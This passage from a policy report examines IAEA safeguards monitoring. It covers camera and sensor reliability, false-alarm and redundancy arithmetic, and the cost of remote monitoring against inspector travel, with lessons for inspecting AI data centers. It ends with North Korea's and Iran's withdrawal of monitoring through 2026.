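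Even if equipment meets the target, failures are common across a large stock of it, so high availability depends on field work as much as on good hardware. The IAEA had 785 camera systems in 2014, so one failure per system every 150 months would mean about 63 a year. Technicians made 35 trips that year to install, replace or maintain cameras, spending 361 days in the field, and spent another 473 days on unattended monitoring systems. In 2019, installing, maintaining and supporting all types of equipment took 1,133 days in the field, not counting travel and rest days.

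None of these reliability figures counts false alarms or inconclusive results. A detector that never breaks down but gives a false alarm every week would not lower them, nor would a working camera whose pictures inspectors can't interpret. Ehinger and Johnson give no count of false alarms at Rokkasho. White and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but for a prototype seal that the IAEA does not use. Anyone planning a new monitoring system therefore has to assume a false-alarm rate and then measure it in a trial.

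### Preventing faults and limiting the damage

At the time of the camera failures, the IAEA and Euratom put new equipment through four standard series of tests, which covered basic operation, resistance to heat and humidity, mechanical strength, and response to electromagnetic interference. The IAEA also ran field tests in plants and watched users for signs of confusion. As the neutron problem showed, these tests are useful only if they match the conditions where the equipment will be installed.

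Durability is hard to test because waiting ten years for a result is impractical. Draft IAEA guidelines from 2002 called for accelerated tests equivalent to ten years of use. Some suppliers doubted that this made sense, since manufacturers often supported their equipment for only five to seven years. A camera that outlasts this support can be difficult to repair because nobody makes the parts.

Backup power has to last until someone can restore the normal supply. Nuclear Engineering International describes a counting module, used with the detectors at CANDU reactors, that can run on its battery for at least three months. An older camera server lasts about 48 hours on backup power, which would cover most power cuts but not an unnoticed one that begins just before a long holiday.

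Local storage protects the record if the communication link fails. The 2002 guidelines called for 100 days of capacity. If the link fails on the first day of that period, the inspectorate has about 14 weeks to repair it or send someone to collect the data.

Technicians can complete a repair in one visit if they bring the right version of each spare part. Pepper and colleagues warn that repairs and upgrades leave an organization with many slightly different units. Without a record of each unit's configuration, staff could put an unmodified camera in a high-radiation area and repeat the mistake of 2000. Because every modification can also introduce a new fault, Pepper and colleagues recommend a new design review each time and the simplest design that meets the need.

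By 2014 the IAEA had set up a station for testing critical devices on delivery and a system for tracking faults in its unattended equipment. More recently, it has used remote links to check which equipment is installed at connected plants, so inspectors don't have to take the inventory themselves.

The same links carry the status messages that warn of a failing device. At the end of 2019, the IAEA was collecting 1,708 data streams from 140 facilities, including 775 from surveillance systems and 559 from electronic seals.

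Even with all these precautions, some equipment will fail. Pepper and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect years of operation without failures, and say that the IAEA must plan for them.

### False alarms and duplicate sensors in a large installation

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 2,000 points in a large data center with one sensor each, and that each sensor is available 99% of the time and produces one false alarm a year.

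On average, 20 sensors are down at any moment. If they fail independently, the number will usually be between 11 and 29. A day with 40 sensors down would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the inspectorate should look for a shared cause.

The sensors also produce 2,000 false alarms a year, or about 5.5 a day. If each takes four hours to resolve, that adds up to 8,000 hours, or about five people working full time. A false-alarm rate that seems trivial for a single sensor could overwhelm a small inspection team, and staff who dismiss five alarms a day may stop checking them properly.

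If the inspectorate adds an independent second sensor at every point, both sensors at a given point are down at the same time only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. The average number of points without a working sensor falls from 20 to 0.2, so at least one point is unmonitored about a fifth of the time.

False alarms, however, double to 11 a day if either sensor can raise one. The inspectorate could instead require both sensors to react within an hour of each other. Two independent false alarms would coincide only about once every two years across the whole site. But the alarm at a point would then stop working whenever either sensor was down. About 40 points would be without a working alarm at any moment, twice as many as with single sensors. Someone trying to avoid an alarm would also have to defeat only one of the two sensors.

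Suppose instead that the two sensors share a power supply that is down 0.5% of the time, and that each sensor has its own faults for another 0.5%. Each sensor is still available about 99% of the time, but both go down whenever the power fails. About ten points are then without a working sensor at any given time, 50 times as many as if the sensors failed independently.

| Arrangement | Points without a working alarm | False alarms |
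|---|---|---|
| One sensor per point | 20 | 5.5 a day |
| Two independent sensors, either can raise the alarm | 0.2 | 11 a day |
| Two independent sensors, both must react within an hour | 40 | One every two years |
| Two sensors with a shared power supply, either can raise the alarm | 10 | 11 a day |

The inspectorate could let either sensor raise an alarm, then have software check the other sensor's record before a person gets involved. The alarm would get a quick review if the other sensor was working and had recorded nothing, and a full investigation if the other sensor was down. This would keep the better coverage that comes from accepting alarms from either sensor, but reduce the work of investigating them.

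A software fault can do more damage than the failure of a shared power supply, because it can affect every sensor of the same model at once. The IAEA's digital camera systems of 2000 were all based on the same camera. Installing two together would have protected against a broken lens, but the same neutrons could have corrupted both clocks. A bad update sent to all 2,000 sensors overnight could disable the whole system, however many duplicates it had.

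To avoid this, an inspectorate can pair different types of sensor, power them separately and install updates on one group at a time. The US national laboratories whose sensor networks ran through the pandemic assessed both duplicate sensors and combinations of different types, and Pawley and colleagues report trade-offs between the approaches tried. Using different types of sensor means technicians have to learn more equipment and keep more spare parts.

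### Telling an innocent outage from a deliberate one

Governments sometimes switch off monitoring equipment openly, but an operator can also disguise interference as a fault. The operator may not need to touch the IAEA's equipment, because it controls the lights, the electricity and whatever stands in front of the camera.

When a camera stops working, inspectors can first look for physical evidence of the cause. If a power cut stopped it, other equipment on the same circuit should have stopped at the same time. If a part wore out, a laboratory may find the damage. An intact tamper switch and an unbroken seal on the housing make interference inside the camera less likely, but they don't rule out someone unplugging it.

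The timing of outages can also help show whether they are accidental. Suppose a camera is down 1% of the time and the plant makes 12 fuel transfers a year, far enough apart that one outage can't affect two of them. The chance that the camera is down during three or more transfers in a given year is about 1 in 5,000. Across 165 such plants, this would happen by chance about once in 30 years.

Even if outages tend to coincide with fuel transfers, they may be unintentional, because the transfers themselves could cause them. Cranes and other heavy machinery can send short bursts of voltage along power cables, and the camera system that Wyle tested stopped working properly when such bursts reached 900 volts. Spent fuel also raises the radiation level around the camera as it passes, which could cause an outage too.

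Repeated failures are suspicious even without such a link. If the IAEA's 785 camera systems had each failed at random, on average once every 150 months, three failures of the same system within a year would have occurred only about once in 16 years across all the systems. Such a series probably has a specific cause, which could be a defective unit, a harsh location or a person's actions.

Technicians can narrow down the cause of a camera's repeated outages by replacing the camera and testing the old one in a laboratory. If the old camera keeps failing there, it is probably defective. If it works there and the replacement fails at the plant, the cause is more likely to be in the plant itself. Technicians can then measure the radiation and the quality of the power supply. If both are normal, and the outages stop once the camera has its own protected power source, interference becomes a more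 plausible explanation, although a loose connection in the old supply would also explain this.

This evidence will rarely prove intent, but an inspectorate can respond without proof. It can add a different type of sensor, visit more often, and require the operator to announce planned power cuts. It can also remeasure the material after every unexplained gap long enough for someone to have removed some, so an operator would gain little from causing outages.

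## Comparing the cost of remote monitoring with inspector travel

Duplicate sensors, spare parts and repair visits cost money that an inspectorate could spend on sending inspectors more often. Remote monitoring saves the IAEA money only if it replaces enough trips to cover its costs. There is little published evidence on whether it does, and some of that evidence suggests it does not.

### What to count, and who pays

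The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. Some states also make voluntary contributions, which can buy equipment, software and training but cannot directly pay for inspections, so the IAEA may find it easier to fund a new camera than another inspector. Under the standard comprehensive agreement, the IAEA and the host state each pay for their own duties.

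| Cost | Belongs to | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, detectors, seals and their replacements | Remote monitoring | IAEA, often with voluntary contributions |
| Cables, power and building work | Remote monitoring | IAEA, host state or operator |
| Data link | Remote monitoring | IAEA |
| Technicians' maintenance visits | Remote monitoring | IAEA |
| Review of pictures and data | Both | IAEA |
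| Inspectors' time, flights and hotels | Visits | IAEA |
| Escorts and interrupted work | Visits | Operator |

Equipment also requires a lot of travel. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the IAEA counted 13,611.5 calendar days in the field for verification, including travel and rest. Installing, maintaining and supporting equipment took another 1,003.5 days, not counting travel and rest. The IAEA also sent out about 6,500 pieces of equipment that year, and inspectors and technicians carried about 4,500 of them by hand.

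The IAEA usually measures effort in person-days of inspection, which include inspectors' time at a facility but not travel, technicians' visits or desk work in Vienna. If a camera saves an inspector a day at the plant but someone in Vienna spends a day reviewing its pictures, the IAEA has saved one person-day of inspection but no working time.

Counting person-days also leaves out the burden on the operator, which can be substantial. Savannah River National Laboratory (2020) describes a US plutonium store that IAEA inspectors have visited for almost 20 years. The facility has since added glovebox work, which makes it harder to limit staff radiation exposure and keep operations going during the annual inventory check.

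### Estimates of the savings

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, or about 1.2 for each of its 233 remotely connected systems. Even if every person-day saved also avoided a day of travel and rest, the total saving would be only about 4% of the IAEA's field days in 2018.

In the 1990s, Germany's support program for the IAEA tested remote transmission at Ahaus, a commercial dry store for spent fuel, with the aim of reducing routine inspections. The project's most important requirement was that authentic data reach Vienna without losses, while cost-effectiveness was only desirable. The trial is therefore more useful as a test of the technology than as evidence of savings.

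*Secure Transfer of Surveillance Data over Internet Using Virtual Private Network Technology* (Smartt, Martinez and colleagues, 2001) gives an itemized budget from a Finnish trial that linked a camera and sensors at an air-sampling station in Helsinki to Vienna between May and November 2000. It compares the cost of an encrypted internet connection with that of a telephone line, rather than the cost of remote monitoring with that of inspector travel.

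The internet connection cost $4,573 in equipment and $22,000 in labor, including $10,000 for training. How quickly it paid for itself depended on how much data was sent. At 250 kilobytes a day, telephone charges came to $16 a month, and the connection would have taken more than 130 years to pay for itself. At two megabytes a day, the output of a single camera, it would have taken about 17 years, and at 25 megabytes a day, 16.5 months.

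These figures show that labor can cost several times as much as hardware. They exclude the camera, the sensors and inspectors' travel, so they cannot establish whether remote monitoring is cheaper than visits.

In *The International Inspection of a U.S. Excess With and Without Remote Monitoring*, Abrams, Nilsen and colleagues (1996) compared remote monitoring with inspector visits. They estimated what it would cost the US Department of Energy to host IAEA inspections at Pantex, a US weapons plant that stored plutonium cores from nuclear weapons. Within the range of monitoring system prices they considered, the department would recover its investment in less than ten years.

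Two years later, Abrams and Nilsen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Pits*, estimated the cost of the first ten years of verification at different visit frequencies. They found that verification could cost the department significantly more than routine storage of the plutonium, and that any measure that reduced the frequency of visits could save it a substantial amount. Both studies cover the host's costs, not the IAEA's, and concern inspections that were hypothetical at the time.

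By 2022, Smartt thought remote data had been shown to reduce inspection effort and cost. She works at Sandia National Laboratories, as did the lead researchers on the Finnish and Pantex studies. Sandia develops monitoring equipment, so independent estimates would be more convincing.

### Integrated safeguards

The IAEA has also reduced inspections without installing monitoring equipment. Once it has concluded that all nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use, it can introduce integrated safeguards, a combination of measures from the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol. Because the IAEA is then more confident that the state has no secret nuclear plants, it can inspect the declared ones less intensively.

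For example, the usual detection goal for spent fuel is three months, which allows for the time a state would need to extract the plutonium. If the IAEA is confident that the state has no secret extraction plant, it can extend the goal to a year, and inspectors can make one routine visit a year instead of four.

*Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that dropping the quarterly visits saved several hundred inspection days at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. A 2004 estimate put the saving at about 5% of all person-days, and about 20% of those at reactors and low-enriched fuel plants.

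The first states came under integrated safeguards in 2001, and 67 were under them by 2018. The savings take time because a state first has to accept an additional protocol, and the IAEA then typically spends several years examining the state more closely before reaching its conclusion. An inspectorate for AI could cut its visits in the same way only if it were confident that a country had no undeclared data centers.

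### A statistical test of remote monitoring

The IAEA introduced remote monitoring and integrated safeguards within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which reduced inspections. A 2024 paper used yearly IAEA data from 1980 to 2022 to try to separate their effects with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay the same.

In this case, the quantity was the number of person-days of inspection in a year. The full model had eight explanatory variables:

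- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards
- the number of nuclear facilities
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants
- the number of states with additional protocols
- the number of remote data streams
- the number of states under integrated safeguards
- voluntary contributions
- the year

Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. Each additional remote data stream was associated with about 2.5 more, although the IAEA's estimate would suggest a decrease. Voluntary contributions had almost no effect.

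These numbers can't be the actual effects. By 2022, 69 states were under integrated safeguards, so saving 176 person-days in each would total about 12,000 a year, nearly as much as all the time IAEA inspectors spend in the field, including travel. The states under integrated safeguards in 2018 included Monaco, Palau and the Holy See, where the IAEA never had 176 days of inspections to save. Most of the real savings must come from a few states with large nuclear industries.

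The result for remote monitoring is just as hard to take literally. The IAEA had about 1,790 data streams in 2022, so the model implies that they added nearly 4,500 person-days. The association has more plausible explanations. Inspectors may have used the time saved by remote monitoring for other work in the field. The IAEA also tends to install remote systems at plants that need a lot of inspection, so data streams and person-days can grow together without one causing the other.

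Additional protocols, remote data streams and integrated safeguards all increased from around 2000, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. One sign of this is that the estimated effects of an additional protocol and integrated safeguards were about equal in size but opposite in direction. Data streams were also absent from the simplest version of the model, which kept only statistically significant variables. In a separate test that used the number of inspections instead of person-days, neither remote monitoring nor integrated safeguards had a significant effect once the model included the other factors.

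The data also have gaps. In some years the IAEA reported how many individual systems sent data remotely, and in others how many facilities or states had such systems. The analysis filled single missing years with the average of the years on either side and left longer gaps blank. Even with complete data, it would have had only 43 yearly values to estimate the effects of eight variables.

The regression is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a remote link at a particular plant. It is better evidence about the IAEA's overall inspection effort, which it gives no sign that remote monitoring has reduced. Recent figures are consistent with this. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by a fifth, while calendar days in the field rose from about 13,600 to over 14,000, according to the IAEA. The amount of nuclear material also grew, so inspectors might have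 needed even more days without remote monitoring.

Comparing the same plant before and after a change would be a better test, but even the 60% fall in IAEA person-days at Georges Besse II is hard to attribute to instruments alone, because the IAEA stopped its scheduled monthly inspections when it introduced continuous weighing.

### The safeguards budget

The IAEA spent €142.9 million from its regular budget on safeguards in 2019, plus €20.1 million from voluntary contributions. In 2004, it spent $103.7 million from its regular budget and $16.3 million from voluntary contributions, according to its *Annual Report 2004* (2005). It carried out 2,302 inspections in 2004, slightly more than the 2,195 in 2018.

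To look for gains in efficiency, Cooley and colleagues divided the IAEA's regular spending by the number of states for which it drew a conclusion. The result changed little from year to year between 2010 and 2019. Instruments kept improving over that period, so Cooley and colleagues concluded that better equipment did not seem to have a significant effect on efficiency.

They acknowledge that this measure may be too crude, because some states need far more inspection than others. The result changes if spending is divided by the amount of nuclear material instead:

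| | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular safeguards spending | €110.2 million | €142.9 million | +30% |
| States with a conclusion | 175 | 183 | +5% |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 172,200 | 216,400 | +26% |
| Spending per state | €630,000 | €781,000 | +24% |
| Spending per significant quantity | €640 | €660 | +3% |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, or about 20% over the period, real spending per state increased by about 4%, while real spending per significant quantity fell by about 14%. The second figure is too favorable to the IAEA, because a spent fuel store that holds twice as much fuel does not need twice as many inspectors. Neither measure can separate the effect of instruments from that of integrated safeguards. Cooley and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that better technology has produced substantial savings.

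### How many trips a system must replace

A system repays its cost if it replaces this many trips a year:

trips = (setup cost / years of use + yearly running cost) / cost of one trip

The IAEA does not publish most of the prices needed for this calculation. Its equipment cost about €4,700 an item on average, but that average includes laboratory instruments and office computers. The following example therefore uses assumed prices for a four-camera system at a storage site.

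| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Cameras, recorder, electronic seals | €100,000 once |
| Installation | Labor, travel, cabling | €40,000 once |
| Data link | Commercial connection | €3,000 a year |
| Maintenance | One technician's trip a year | €4,000 a year |
| Replacement parts | 5% of the equipment's price | €5,000 a year |
| Review | 10 working days at €600 | €6,000 a year |
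| One inspection trip | Two inspectors for four days each, including travel | €8,000 |

The inspection trip costs €4,800 for eight days of staff time, €1,400 for flights, and €1,800 for hotels and allowances. The two inspectors each spend two days at the plant, so the trip provides four person-days of inspection.

Spread over ten years, the setup costs €14,000 a year. Running the system costs another €18,000, for a total of €32,000. The system therefore has to replace four trips a year to break even. Interest on the initial investment would raise the annual cost slightly.

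Whether remote monitoring pays for itself depends on how often inspectors would otherwise come. If it replaced 11 of the 12 yearly checks at a store of separated plutonium, it would save €88,000 a year and easily cover its cost. At a spent fuel store with four checks a year, inspectors would still come once to verify the inventory, so the system could replace only three trips, which would not quite cover its cost. Under integrated safeguards, the same store may need only one visit a year, which leaves no trips to replace.

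The result also changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Trips to replace each year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| System lasts five years instead of ten | 5.8 |
| Review takes 40 days a year instead of 10 | 6.3 |
| Inspectors and technicians travel at half the cost | 7.5 |
| Voluntary contributions pay for equipment and installation | 2.3 |
| Each avoided visit also saves the operator €2,000 | 3.2 |
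| Site already has cameras and needs only a €10,000 link | 0.5 |

A monitoring system could realistically have a shorter useful life in an AI data center, because the operator may replace the data center's hardware and rearrange the building long before the system wears out.

Cheaper travel weakens the case for remote monitoring. The IAEA's regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo reduce travel costs, and Cooley and colleagues report that basing inspectors there has doubled the number of inspection days they can conduct. For countries with many plants close together, a regional office may save more than cameras would.

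The last row is probably the most common case. At many sites, the IAEA needs cameras anyway to maintain continuity of knowledge, so it only has to decide whether to connect them. A link that costs €4,000 a year in total then covers its cost if it replaces one trip every two years. The IAEA's estimate for 2010 works out to about 0.3 trips replaced per system per year, but several systems at one plant can share a link. On these assumptions, the links may have roughly covered their costs.

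The comparison should count only the costs that the IAEA avoids by canceling a trip. Using its average costs would greatly overstate the savings, because most of its safeguards spending goes to laboratories, analysts, computers and other costs that remain when a trip is canceled. In 2018, the IAEA spent €138.6 million from its regular budget on safeguards, or about €10,200 for each calendar day in the field. At that rate, the eight-day trip would cost about €81,000, and a four-camera system would appear to pay for itself by replacing one trip every two and a half years.

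### Gains that person-days miss

Without some of its instruments, the IAEA would have had to hire more inspectors. Watching a plant around the clock takes 1,095 person-days a year. At the example's €600 a day, that would cost about €657,000 in staff time alone, roughly 20 times the yearly cost of the camera system. Most of these savings don't appear as a drop in person-days, because the IAEA installed the instruments instead of creating the posts. Smartt expects a similar choice at plants that package spent fuel for final disposal, where the pace of work may require inspectors on site unless they can receive the data remotely.

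Detecting faults earlier can also spare inspectors from remeasuring a whole store. Suppose remeasuring takes 40 person-days, the same as ten of the example's trips. If nightly status messages prevent one remeasurement every ten years, they save the equivalent of one trip a year, and the system has to replace only three others to pay for itself. Detecting a real diversion months earlier would be worth far more, but nobody can put a reliable price on it.

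The calculation also omits radiation dose. Smartt notes that the growing number of spent fuel casks in dry storage could expose inspectors to more radiation. Remote monitoring reduces the time they spend near the casks. It reduces dose most if the electronics are kept where technicians can repair them without approaching the fuel.

Remote monitoring also continues to provide data when inspectors cannot travel, as in the pandemic, or can travel only at great expense. Nuclear Engineering International reports more than 14,500 days in the field for 2021, including 2,136 in quarantine. At the example's rate, the quarantine days would have cost about €1.3 million in staff time.

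Small reactors in remote places could make long trips more common. If distance doubled the cost of every trip, including technicians' trips, the system in the example would break even by replacing 2.3 trips a year instead of four.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of visits. An inspector who comes to check a seal may notice a new door or a crane that the operator has not declared, whereas a camera records only what is in front of it. If the IAEA cancels the visit because it can now check the seal remotely, it loses that chance.

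## Responding when a state switches off or withholds monitoring

IAEA equipment keeps working only as long as the host state allows it. North Korea has expelled the agency's inspectors twice. Iran has withheld recordings and removed cameras. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has also kept inspectors away from most of its enriched uranium. The IAEA could not force either country to restore access, so it reported what it knew and left the response to other governments.

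### From a technical query to the Security Council

When monitoring stops or the evidence doesn't fit a state's declaration, the IAEA follows roughly this procedure:

1. Inspectors ask the state to explain and request access. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can also ask for a special inspection, which may cover places it does not normally visit.
2. If the answers don't settle the matter, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
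3. The Board can declare that a particular step by the state is essential and urgent. It can find the state in noncompliance with its agreement, or find that the IAEA is unable to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material.
4. The Board reports noncompliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop technical assistance to the state.
5. The Security Council can demand compliance, impose sanctions or authorize force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

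The findings in the third step do not require proof of diversion. If they did, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out. The Board made both findings about Iran in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Only the Security Council can compel a state to do anything. The procedure also has no fixed deadlines, so it moves as fast as the Board's members want it to.

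### North Korea's false declaration, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The next month, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors visited Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and took samples of dust, plutonium and waste.

Laboratories could work out from these samples when North Korea had separated the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. The share of plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Within months, the IAEA knew that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted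 to grams or kilograms.

In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites that it suspected held waste from undisclosed plutonium separations. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on April 1. The Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and for most of the following year it let inspectors do little more than service their cameras and seals.

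In May 1994, North Korea began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. Measuring rods from known positions in the reactor would have shown how long they had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier core and taken its plutonium. North Korea would not let inspectors select rods and set them aside. The IAEA knew about the unloading as it happened, and within weeks it told the Security Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. US intelligence estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons, but nobody could verify that estimate.

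The crisis ended with a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon and put seals on the spent fuel rods, which held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities.

### Two expulsions, in 2002 and 2009

The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program, and the fuel oil deliveries soon stopped. On December 12, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. Ten days later it began removing them itself, and by December 24 it had cut the seals and disabled the cameras at all the frozen facilities. The last inspectors left on December 31.

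The IAEA knew almost immediately that North Korea had switched off the monitoring, because it had people on the site. After they left, it could not tell whether North Korea was separating plutonium from the rods. North Korea claimed to have finished the separation by the end of June 2003, and in January 2004 it showed American visitors the empty storage pond.

North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in February. The Council expressed concern but took no further action. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

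Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another deal and confirmed within days that North Korea had shut down the reactor and four other facilities at Yongbyon. They installed new seals and cameras, but the arrangement covered only those facilities. It did not give the IAEA the right to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made since 2002, or to look for enrichment elsewhere.

In September 2008, during a dispute with the United States, North Korea had the IAEA remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. It readmitted inspectors in October, after the United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In April 2009, the day after the Security Council criticized a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea ended its cooperation for good and told the inspectors to remove their equipment and leave. It tested its second nuclear weapon in May.

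Visiting American scientists saw a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon in November 2010. The hall was in a building at the fuel fabrication plant, which the IAEA had monitored until April 2009. Since then, the IAEA has had to follow North Korea's program mainly through satellite images, which can show steam from a reactor building but not how much plutonium is inside.

### Which monitoring Iran had to accept

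Iran accepted some monitoring under its safeguards agreement and some under the 2015 nuclear deal. The legal consequences of ending it are different.

| Monitoring | Basis | When Iran ended or restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras at declared nuclear facilities | Safeguards agreement, in force since 1974 | From July 2025 |
| Early design information on new facilities | Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements under that agreement | February 2021 |
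| Wider access under the additional protocol | Signed in 2003 but never ratified, applied provisionally from 2016 | February 2021 |
| Cameras in centrifuge workshops, online enrichment monitor | 2015 deal | Data withheld from February 2021, equipment removed in June 2022 |

Iran argued that it could stop carrying out its side of the deal because the United States had left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. On the same day, Iran stopped the equipment in the last row and stopped providing early design information. Its argument covers the equipment but not the design information, because the IAEA considers providing that information a duty that Iran can change only with the agency's consent.

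### Withheld recordings and 27 removed cameras

In February 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed, as a stopgap, that the cameras in the centrifuge workshops would keep recording but Iran would hold the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions within three months, and otherwise erase them. The two sides extended the arrangement once, until June. In September, with memory cards filling up, they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the cards, which would stay in Iran under joint seal.

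Storing monitoring data on memory cards that inspectors could not read preserved a record but gave the IAEA no warning. If Iran had moved a hundred centrifuges to a secret plant, the cards might have held a record of the move, but inspectors could not have seen it.

Such a record can fail, as it did at the Karaj workshop, which made centrifuge parts. An attack in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there and badly damaged another. The destroyed camera's storage unit went missing. Iran suspected that the attackers had hacked the cameras and did not let the IAEA install new ones until December. The IAEA therefore had no pictures of the workshop for about half a year.

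In June 2022, the Board criticized Iran for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. About 40 cameras required by the safeguards agreement kept running. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency would lose continuity of knowledge within three or four weeks without the removed equipment. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges.

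Inspectors kept measuring Iran's enriched uranium at declared plants until June 2025. But they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had, so they could not tell whether it had enough to equip a secret plant.

### The attacks of 2025 and the course of 2026

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in noncompliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. That day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the bombing on June 22.

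The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks started and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. Up to that point, monitoring had stopped because of the attacks and the danger to staff, not because Iran had refused it. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

The attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared facilities, including seven that held nuclear material. The IAEA doesn't know the location of another, the new plant at Isfahan. The other 13 were unaffected, so damage could not explain a lack of access to them.

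In September 2025, Iran's foreign minister and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Its text is not public, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report from that November, gives the main terms. The IAEA would give advance notice of inspections at facilities unaffected by the bombing, and Iran would report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material as soon as possible.

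Within two days of signing the Cairo agreement, the IAEA announced inspections at four unaffected facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at unaffected facilities in Isfahan. At first Iran admitted inspectors to only one of these facilities, a research reactor in Tehran. Access then improved, but Iran said all cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council, and Iran never delivered the report on the bombed sites. When the Board passed another resolution on November 20, Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

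| Period | Where inspectors had access | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to late August 2025 | Nowhere | Attacks, withdrawal of inspectors, suspension law |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | 12 of the 13 unaffected facilities, at least once each | Cairo agreement signed and terminated |
| March to May 2026 | Nowhere | New attacks from February 28 |
| June 1 to 3, 2026 | Bushehr nuclear power plant | Truce talks |
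| June to early September 2026 | Nowhere | Memorandum with the United States, then renewed fighting |
| September to November 2026 | Bushehr only | Report to the Security Council |

By February, inspectors had visited every unaffected facility except a power plant in early construction, which held no nuclear material. So Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites even after terminating the Cairo agreement. That progress ended with the second round of attacks. The June 2026 memorandum briefly raised hopes that inspections would resume, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi was working out the practical arrangements. Iran says the United States resumed its attacks three weeks after signing the memorandum.

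In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency was asking for "incremental steps" toward access, which suggests it no longer expected everything to reopen at once. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board that inspectors had long been ready to return and accused Iran of stonewalling.

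Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on November 29 that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The two sides were still deadlocked in early December.

### Iran's case and the IAEA's replies

In September 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Iran has not suspended its obligations but is unable to perform them. He relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allow a state to suspend an obligation if unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. He adds that the IAEA was the first to stop inspections, for safety reasons, and that Iran can't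 guarantee inspectors' safety while the threats continue. He blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. In a February 2026 letter, Grossi told Iran that cooperation could not depend on perceived threats being removed first (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

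Najafi is right about the danger. New attacks began the day after that February report, and by the end of April a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor had been damaged. No inspectorate could responsibly send people into bombed tunnels during an air campaign.

Iran's inability to comply explains less of what it did between the attacks. Iran could have sent the overdue written report on its uranium without admitting anyone to a dangerous place. The IAEA also offered to examine the new enrichment plant's design in Tehran instead of at the site. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly reaching the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, though the IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

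Iran also fears that inspections help its enemies choose targets. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and says that demands for wartime inspections are attempts to gather intelligence for further strikes. The article offers no evidence for the accusation against Grossi. It also says Iran asked the inspectors to leave, whereas the IAEA reports that it withdrew them itself.

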